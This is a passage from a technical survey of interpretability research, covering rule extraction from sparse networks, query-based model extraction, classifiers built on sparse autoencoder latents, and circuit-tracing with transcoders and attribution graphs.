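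This success depends on the printed tolerance. The best possible probe for a two-literal address clause has an error of 3/112, or about 0.027, just below 1/32, the error at which the algorithm must accept. The printed counting lemma also allows this error, since its limit for two literals is 1/16. If we tightened the tolerance to 1/256 to match the correction to the lemma suggested earlier, the algorithm would reject the address clauses, and its best tree would reach 75% agreement.

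An equally sparse network avoids the problem. It has an extra neuron for each address, which is active when the selected data bit is −1 and has an output weight of −1. This network outputs +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, and exactly one of its eight neurons is active on each input. Each neuron corresponds to one leaf of the tree, so every clause on a path from the root is an exact sum of activations.

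| Representation | Error for one address literal | Error for two address literals | Best tree with the printed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and four activations | 1/8 | not tested | 1 test, 62.5% agreement |
| Constant, four activations and inputs | 0 | 3/112 | 7 tests, 100% agreement |
| Eight activations | 0 | 0 | 7 tests, 100% agreement |

The two networks have the same sparsity limit, k = 1, but only the second represents the tree's steps linearly in its hidden layer. A layer can also represent every step linearly without being sparse. Suppose the eight neurons feed another layer of eight, each of which adds up all the original activations except a different one. Seven of the eight new neurons are active on every input, yet we can recover any original activation by dividing the new layer's total by seven and then subtracting the activation of the new neuron that leaves it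 out. Therefore, neither sparsity nor linear representation implies the other.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

Research on copying networks through queries also gives guarantees, most of which don't assume sparsity. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs. The algorithm queries the network along a random line, where the output is piecewise linear. The slope changes where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in the gradient there reveals that neuron's weights.

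The difficult case is a group of neurons that switch at almost the same point. The proof shows that a much smaller network can approximate such a group. This simplification comes from the similarity between the neurons and doesn't depend on how many are active.

The same class is hard to learn without queries, when the learner cannot choose the inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these networks from random Gaussian examples.

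Some methods recover the weights exactly. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) includes a method for networks with one hidden layer that satisfy a regularity condition. For a network with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, the method needs on the order of 100,000 queries, about as many as there are weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) recovers deeper networks, up to the order and scaling of their neurons, under an assumption about their linear regions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) covers multi-layer networks that use polynomials instead of ReLUs.

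How often neurons switch matters more when the attacker sees only the predicted class. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims a polynomial-time attack and reports extracting about a million parameters from an image classifier. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim, because a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as depth increases. A neuron that is almost always inactive should cause less trouble, because ignoring it changes the output for few inputs.

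These methods don't help with distillation, because they return a network of the same kind as the source, whose weights we already know.

### What an extraction theorem would have to assume

Apart from the route through low-degree polynomials, no published theorem appears to use activation sparsity to extract a simpler model. The closest results use other kinds of structure. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) proves that a simple algorithm can exactly recover certain two-layer networks with sparse weights. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) proves that distillation can transfer a parity function to a student neural network, because the teacher's first-layer weights differ between relevant and irrelevant bits. For a parity of m bits, the proof requires the student to have at least about m × 2ᵐ hidden neurons.

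Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, do use sparsity, but of features, and they derive a limit on how small the student can be. If each feature is absent on a share α of inputs, they argue that a layer of width d can carry at most d · g(α) features, where

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))).

A sparse autoencoder identified 28,665 features in one layer of the language model Pythia-410M, with α = 0.9924. This gives g ≈ 27 and a minimum width of 1,065.

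There are reasons to doubt this limit. The paper only sketches the proof, and the formula goes to infinity at α = 0, where Sarkar and Deka give its value as 1. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024, and a copy of it would match its predictions perfectly. Sarkar and Deka's student of that width still had a distillation loss of 0.586, compared with 1.320 for a student of width 128. Most of the loss in the wider students therefore can't come from a geometric limit. Even if the bound were right, it would not show how to build the student.

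To get an extraction theorem from sparsity, we would have to assume something about when each neuron is active. Suppose that at most one neuron is active at a time, that the network outputs only 0 and 1, and that each neuron is active exactly when some short clause is true. An elementary argument then gives an efficient algorithm:

1. Run the network on sample inputs and save one input that activates each neuron.
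2. Flip the bits of that input one at a time. The bits that switch the neuron off are the ones in its clause, and their values in the saved input complete the clause.
3. Output the rule "1 if any of these clauses is true, otherwise 0".

In the two-bit index network, flipping a₁, a₂ or d₃ on the input P switches off the third neuron, and flipping any other bit does not. The third neuron's clause is therefore "a₁ = +1, a₂ = −1 and d₃ = +1". Finding all four clauses takes 24 flips.

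The sample may miss neurons that are rarely active. With 1,000 neurons, about a million sample inputs are enough to find, with 95% probability, every neuron that is active on at least 0.001% of inputs. The remaining neurons together affect at most 1% of inputs, so the extracted rules have a fidelity of at least 99%. With 100 input bits, flipping them adds at most 100,000 evaluations. If the clauses also describe the neurons on the flipped inputs, this method achieves PAC-distillation in polynomial time for any input distribution, without requiring linear representation.

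Sparsity ensures that only one rule applies at a time, which makes the list easy to read, but the list's simplicity depends mostly on whether its clauses are short. A neuron's weighted sum can test whether most of 50 bits are +1, and no short clause describes that. A polysemantic neuron has no single short clause either. The latents of a sparse autoencoder may come closer, but their inputs are activations rather than bits, so we would first have to find simple conditions for when each latent is active.

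## Building small classifiers on sparse features

A small classifier can use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as its inputs. This avoids having to describe which texts activate each latent, which is hard. The network's lower layers and the SAE convert a text into latent activations, and a short formula or a few rules convert a handful of these into a decision.

### Fitting the classifier

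The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on each text up to a chosen layer and record the activation vector at every token.
2. Encode each vector with the SAE.
3. Pool the codes over the tokens, so that each text has one number per latent.
4. Select a few latents.
5. Fit a classifier to these numbers and a label for each text.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. An L1 penalty on the weights sets many of them to exactly zero. Alternatives include shallow decision trees and rule lists. A rule list checks conditions in a fixed order and stops at the first one that holds.

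The simplest way to pool is to keep only the last token's activations. This can work because the last token is the only position in most language models that can draw on the whole text. But a latent for insults may be active only on the insult. Suppose a latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 3, 0, 0 in one text and 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 in another. The last token gives 0 for both. The maximum gives 3 and 0.4, and the sum gives 3 and 1.2. If we binarize these values, replacing those above 1 with 1 and the rest with 0, the maximum still distinguishes the two texts but the sum doesn't. Sums also grow with length, so a long text can pass the threshold through many weak activations.

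*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) selects latents by computing each one's average activation on the positive and on the negative training examples, then keeping the k latents with the largest absolute difference. This takes little compute but can rank latents badly. For example, a latent that is 0.5 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one separates the classes perfectly, but it ranks below a nearly useless latent that averages 10 on positives and 9 on negatives and varies widely within both. The method also scores latents one at a time, so it can pick several that duplicate each other and miss one that is useful only in combination with others.

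### The true label or the network's answer

This procedure is distillation only if the labels in the last step are the network's outputs. A classifier trained on true labels from a dataset learns the task from the network's features, but isn't trained to copy the network. High accuracy on the true labels doesn't guarantee high fidelity to the network, because the classifier and the network can be wrong on different texts.

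Kantamneni and colleagues use true labels throughout, and for many of their tasks the network has no output for a classifier to copy. One task is to tell whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, which a language model doesn't output unless prompted. An experimenter could add the question to the text and use as the label whichever of "yes" and "no" the model assigns the higher probability. Any unlabelled text could then serve as training data.

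In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the network's own behaviour more directly. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B answer factual questions, used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers, and trained a logistic regression to predict the grade from sparse autoencoder latents recorded on the question. The regression's macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, was above 0.8 when the question came with the correct background text. It fell by about 20% when they removed or altered that text.

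This is still not distillation, because the classifier predicts whether the model's answer will be wrong without predicting the answer itself. Latents from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted the 9B model's grades about as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. The classifier may therefore mostly recognize hard questions, in which case we would learn little from it about how the larger model computes its answers.

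### Gains over a last-token baseline

In their main experiments, Gallifant and colleagues tested classifiers on safety tasks: detecting attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, screening harmful prompts, and recognizing toxic text in five languages. They summed each latent's activations over the tokens, binarized the sums at a threshold of 1, and trained a logistic regression on the binarized values of all the latents. They compared it with a classifier on weighted word counts and with a dense probe, which is a logistic regression on the last token's whole activation vector.

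The SAE classifiers often beat both. In an experiment that varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection, they reached a macro F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probe. But another set of toxicity results shows almost no difference. It covers three layers of two 9B models, with texts in the original languages and in English translation. The SAE classifier scored higher in seven of these twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and its average advantage was less than 0.001.

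These classifiers are also large, since they use all 16,384 or 131,072 latents. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the ten latents with the largest mean difference at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model, macro F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.784 for all the latents and 0.770 for the dense probe. For someone who wants a readable model, that is a fairly small loss in exchange for using far fewer latents.

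### Stronger dense baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on dense activations, using 113 two-way classification tasks and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE classifiers used 16 or 128 latents from the last token. The dense classifiers used five methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

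Kantamneni and colleagues measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAE classifiers available. They don't compare the best of many SAE classifiers with a single baseline, which would favour SAEs because with enough attempts one of them does well by luck. Instead, for each task, they pick the method with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on separate test data. They do this first with only the dense methods and then with the SAE classifiers added. If the best dense method has a validation AUC of 0.91 and an SAE classifier has 0.92, they pick the SAE classifier. If it then has a lower test AUC than the dense method, adding SAE classifiers has made the practitioner's result worse.

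The researchers picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. They had expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit noise. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and they flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions, and tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

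Pooling over tokens looked more promising at first. On a random subset of 60 tasks, SAE classifiers that used only the last token beat the dense baseline 2.2% of the time, and those that used each latent's maximum over the text beat it 19.6% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the dense side use the whole text too, with a probe that computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights α₁, α₂, … are the softmax of x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …

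Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1. Training finds the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and the vector v, which determines what information the probe uses from each token. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If some tasks were ties or dropped out for another reason, the whole effect of the better baseline comes from five tasks. The AUC values for individual tasks show how it can change the ranking:

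| Task | Dense probe, last token | Best SAE classifier | Dense probe, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in the New York time zone | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Question is about belief states | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The SAE column shows whichever of six variants scored best on the test data. This favours the SAE, but its only wins in this table are by less than 0.01.

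### What a matched comparison would need

Both studies pool SAE codes over tokens, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, so pooling alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. But Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifiers use every token, while their dense probe uses only the last one, so some of the SAE classifiers' advantage may come from using more of the text.

The studies also differ in almost every other choice. Gallifant and colleagues use all the latents in their main tests, while Kantamneni and colleagues use at most 128. Binarizing worked well with sums in the first study but made results worse with maxima in the second. Wider dictionaries lowered scores in the first and made little difference in the second. The first reports F1 on a few safety tasks, and the second reports AUC on a broad collection. The published numbers don't show which of these differences matters most.

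Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend fixing the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort, then varying the pooling, the selection of latents and the capacity of the classifier. Classifiers on sparse latents and on raw activations should both have a sensible way of using all the tokens. Taking the maximum of each raw activation across tokens is a poor choice because the axes of a residual stream usually have no individual meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly.

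When the goal is to extract a simpler model, the comparison should also be between classifiers of similar size. A classifier on sixteen latents could be compared with one on sixteen principal components, or with a dense probe whose weights have an L1 penalty. The labels should be the network's own answers, since neither study's accuracy figures measure fidelity to the network.

A comparison from 2026 has a similar problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe CLaS-Bench, a test of how well researchers can control the language in which a model answers. Directions computed from raw activations scored 84.5, while those computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, 20 and 25, partly because SAEs were not available for every layer, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the SAE.

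### Reading the classifier

The advantage of an SAE classifier is that we can look up what each input means. Kantamneni and colleagues generated a description of the best single latent for each task, using an SAE with 131,072 latents. One latent is often enough for a good classifier:

| Task | AUC of one latent | Description of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
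| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| News story is fake | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organizations |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Message is spam | 0.907 | Text messaging |
| Headline is from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |

The description for Italy must be wrong or incomplete, since a latent with that AUC clearly responds to Italian content. The last row probably reflects a shortcut in the dataset. For three news-topic tasks, a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 because it separated the texts by length. A classifier built on that latent would fail on news stories of a different length.

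The "living room" latent failed in a similar way. Its AUC dropped to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. They also translated the phrase itself into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French. The rule "if this latent is active, the text mentions a living room" was closer to a rule about an English phrase, though we would probably have read it as one about living rooms. Dense probes also tended to hold up better than SAE classifiers across the eight tasks on which the researchers changed the inputs in this way.

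### When nobody knows the concept in advance

We need labels to train a dense probe, but an SAE gives us a list of candidate concepts before we have chosen a question, and we can reuse that list for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a well-tuned dense probe when the target is known, and they see a better case for SAEs in discovery. They cite a 2025 paper in which Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs to find unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

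Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries that support this view, but then found that they could have made both with dense probes. On the task of distinguishing human from ChatGPT text, the best latent had an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. When they ran the dense probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

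The second discovery was of mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent was often active on sentences labelled grammatical that were plainly not, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where they disagreed, the latent matched the vote much more often than a dense probe did. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all sentences, though, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The dense probe also gave high scores to mislabelled sentences, so it could have led to the same discovery.

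In both cases the researchers already had two labelled classes, and only the cue that separated them was unknown. Searching for a concept with no labels would be a fairer test of the argument, because a dense probe can't be trained without them. SAEs also have practical advantages when labels exist. Public collections already come with descriptions of the latents, and a classifier on several latents can reveal several separate cues, while a dense probe gives a single direction.

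### Trees and rules that copy the network

Kantamneni et al. and Gallifant et al. fit only logistic regressions to latents, so we can't learn from their results how large a tree or rule list on latents must be, or how faithfully it would copy the network. Building such a tree would be straightforward. We would ask the model a yes-or-no question about many texts, record its answers, binarize a few selected latents and fit a tree that predicts the answers.

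A classifier on 16 binary latents is a function of 16 bits, and its truth table has 65,536 rows, which is small by the standards of tree extraction. However, the methods that extract such functions efficiently through queries don't work here, because they require setting the bits freely. We can't set the latents directly, and many of the 65,536 combinations may not occur for any text. We must therefore learn the tree from the combinations that real texts produce, and add tests wherever a specialized latent has absorbed part of a general one.

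A tree can also have high fidelity without explaining why the model gives its output. For example, a latent near the network's output may be active whenever the model is about to output "yes", and a tree that tests only that latent would almost always agree with the model. Latents from an earlier layer would explain more, but a small tree built on them is less likely to match the output, because later layers may still transform them considerably.

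### What the small classifier leaves out

A classifier with 16 latents has 17 parameters, one weight for each latent and a constant, but it can't run without the language model and the encoder. Reading layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B requires running about half of the model's 42 layers. Gemma's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, so an encoder for 131,072 latents adds about 470 million weights.

We can skip most of the encoder in a JumpReLU SAE, because each latent depends only on its own row of weights and its own threshold. Sixteen latents need about 57,000 weights. A TopK SAE needs the full encoder, because whether a latent is active depends on how it ranks among all the others. A dense probe on the last token needs 3,584 weights and the same lower layers, so it takes less compute in either case.

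The classifier thus saves at most about half the computation of running the whole network. It simplifies only the last step of the decision, which also limits what we can verify. We can go through the leaves of a tree to see what it does for every combination of latents, but the lower layers still determine which texts produce which combination.

### A dictionary cut to 197 latents

If a few latents are enough for one task, perhaps a modest number would be enough for all of them. The core of 197 latents that Martin-Linares and Ling reached after seven rounds of training is 0.3% of a dictionary of about 65,000, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each round, they ranked latents by an estimate of how much each one affects the model's next-token loss. At one token, the estimate is

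|a (g · w)|,

where a is the latent's activation, w is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector. A latent with activation 3 along a direction in which the loss has slope 0.02 scores 0.06. For each latent they took a high percentile of these scores over many tokens. They then kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total.

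Martin-Linares and Ling trained one SAE around the 197 chosen directions and, as a control, another around 197 random ones. The chosen directions stayed in use throughout training, while the random ones became almost entirely inactive, which suggests that the chosen directions are useful.

But this doesn't show that 197 latents are enough. The 90% refers only to a pool of the previous core and the first group of other latents, not to the whole dictionary. Martin-Linares and Ling also never test the core alone. Every SAE they evaluate has the core plus tens of thousands of newly trained latents, and every reconstruction uses some of the new ones.

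The selection rule also disfavors latents for rare concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling score each latent by a percentile of its activations, giving the 99th as an example. A latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens then scores zero, however much it matters when it is active. The rule would almost certainly exclude a latent for living rooms, even though that latent makes a nearly perfect classifier for its task.

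The size of the core also depends on the settings. With 20 to 80 active latents per token, few latents survived from one round to the next, and with 640 the training broke down. The 197 latents come from runs with 320 active latents per token. To test directly how far the dictionary can shrink, one could fit classifiers to these 197 latents alone, on tasks like those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and compare them with classifiers that can use any latents from the full dictionary.

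## Building circuits from sparse features

A classifier on a few latents doesn't explain the computation in the network's lower layers. A circuit is meant to explain that computation too, by tracing how features or components in several layers affect one another from input to output.

### Circuits of SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of each layer. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate term, so inserting the SAEs doesn't change the network's output. Every latent and error term can then be a node in a circuit.

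To find out which nodes matter, Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m that measures the behaviour, here ln P("are") − ln P("is"). A node's effect is the change in m when the network processes the first input but the node takes the value a′ that it has on the second. Running the network once for every node would be slow, so they estimate the effect from the slope:

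effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all the nodes. It can miss an effect that starts above a threshold. If m = ReLU(a − 1) and a goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at a = 0 is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

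They keep the nodes whose average effect over many pairs exceeds a threshold, then estimate the effects of edges similarly and apply a second threshold. The resulting circuit describes a task rather than a single prompt.

They tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, including sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does". To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average over the task's data and computed

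faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 4 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for C, the faithfulness is 0.5. This is a ratio of averages, so unlike fidelity it is not a share of inputs.

On average over the four constructions, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the latents, because an error term counts as one node but is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested circuits without error terms. Removing the errors on attention and feed-forward outputs did limited damage, but removing those on the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because latents in the earliest layers often respond to specific words that the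 test sentences may not contain.

A circuit small enough for a person to annotate may explain much less. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, which had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit still suggests a mechanism in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry the subject's number past it, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

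None of these circuits is a stand-alone smaller model, since running one requires both the network and its SAEs. The 18 SAEs have 32,768 latents each and about 600 million weights in total, more than eight times as many as Pythia-70M. Once the SAEs are trained, finding each new circuit takes little computation, though someone still has to interpret the nodes.

### Removing a spurious cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched gender much more often than profession.

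The circuit for this classifier contained 67 latents. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, and set them to zero. They call the method SHIFT. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 in the gender column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
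|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT needed no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. After further training on the original biased data, its classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none of those in the corresponding circuit were interpretable.

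This is good evidence that the latents affect the classifier as their descriptions suggest. However, gender is easy to recognize in a list of latents, and a person might overlook a cue such as the formatting of a particular website. The method also edits the full model rather than extracting a smaller one, so the classifier stays the same size.

### Transcoders

SAEs have a disadvantage for circuits that cross a feed-forward block. A latent's direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one latent on another depends on which neurons are active. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replace the block with a transcoder, a wider block with sparse activations. It is trained like an SAE, except that it has to reproduce the block's output rather than its own input. *Transcoder-based Circuit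 Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), for example, combines the squared error on that output with an L1 penalty on the latents.

Suppose latent s in an early transcoder writes the direction d, and latent t in a later one computes the dot product of its input with r. Along the direct path through the residual stream, s contributes

z_s (d · r)

to the sum that determines whether t is active. The activation z_s depends on the input, but the weight d · r doesn't. If the weight is 0.6, s contributes 3 when its activation is 5, and 1.2 when its activation is 2. We can therefore read some connections directly from the weights and check afterwards which of them matter on a given text.

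Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

### A replacement for every feed-forward layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

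ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^(ℓ′→ℓ) z^(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ.

Here z^(ℓ′) contains the latent activations at layer ℓ′, and W^(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the directions that these latents add at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a penalty that levels off for strong activations, so each strongly active latent adds a roughly fixed amount to the penalty.

Replacing every feed-forward block with these outputs, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a model that can process any text on its own. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement, with 10 million latents, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes many easy tokens and all of the original's mistakes, so the 50% doesn't measure how often the two models agree on ordinary text.

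The replacement is also large. The transcoder covers 17 layers, so if its latents are spread evenly across them, each latent has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors. If the activation vectors had 1,000 entries, 10 million latents would need 100 billion weights. The advantage is that only about 88 latents are active on each token, and many have a recognizable meaning.

### Building a graph for one prompt

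Since the replacement model disagrees with the original so often, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the original feed-forward output and the transcoder's output as a fixed error term.
3. They hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization layers at their recorded values.
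4. They calculate the contribution of each active latent, input token and error term to every later latent and to the output.
5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The second step restores the original outputs. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method, also describes this step. With attention and normalization fixed, the summed input to each latent is a linear function of the earlier latents' activations, so the contributions along its incoming edges add up exactly to that input. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph.

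The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote latents for words that start with the same letter, and these promote "DAG".

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from latents and tokens rather than from error terms or removed nodes. For one acronym prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

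### How much passes through the error terms

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so we can't trace influence back past it. To measure how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and multiply them along each path. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one latent and 30% from an error term, and the latent gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. Then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the influence on the output leads back to the token and 44% to errors. The replacement score is the share that leads back to tokens, here 56%.

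An example graph built with the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error terms. A graph for the same prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a replacement score of 0.37. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Path length can explain why two graphs with nearly equal completeness have such different replacement scores. If 20% of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence is traceable after two steps but only 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

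Sometimes the errors obscure most of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't show why the model refused. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, but with diminishing returns.

### Missing attention

Holding the attention weights fixed makes the contributions linear, but leaves out how the model computed those weights. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because the one before it was also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option,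 but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

Attention weights depend on products of queries, which represent the information relevant to a token, and keys, which represent the information available from earlier tokens. Researchers can therefore assign contributions to pairs of latents, one from the query side and one from the key side, though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Kamath and colleagues (2025) have made progress with this approach. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the results are usually not simple, because the relevant computation is spread over many attention heads.

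### From one prompt to many

The error terms make the corrected model match the original exactly on the prompt they were computed from, but they may be wrong for any other prompt. Suppose the original outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, so the error term is 3. If the original outputs 4 on a different prompt and the transcoder outputs 5, adding the old error term gives 8, which is further from 4 than the uncorrected output.

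Even on the original prompt, a graph can give the correct output through the wrong mechanism. Suppose that on every training text about Copenhagen, one layer of the network produces p and the next layer produces q in response to p. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both with a single latent that writes p and q directly, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two latents. The graph would then wrongly predict that blocking p leaves q unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues observed a similar simplification. Separate transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that was missing from the cross-layer graph.

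They therefore test their graphs by changing latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When they made the same change in the corrected and original models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

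To describe more than one prompt, we can use the fixed weights between latents. Many of these weights connect latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the weight V from latent s to latent t by

E[z_s z_t] / E[z_t],

where E is the average over many texts. A pair that is never active together gets zero. Unfortunately, this also removes the connection when one latent always suppresses the other. Single-prompt graphs have the same gap, because they include only active latents by default.

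The fixed weights worked best for a narrow task, adding numbers below 100. On the problem 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. They also found many interpretable connections between the latents that are active across all 10,000 such addition problems. The corresponding graph for the 18-layer model has 2,931 latents, which may be too many for a person to follow one by one.

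The main drawback of this approach is training the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes significant resources. They suggest separate transcoders or plain neurons as alternatives. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs for models that already have transcoders.

### Grouping and labelling nodes automatically

Interpreting a graph still takes a lot of manual work. Three latents in the "DAG" graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them by hand into a "supernode" because only the word's initial D matters here. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates this merging.

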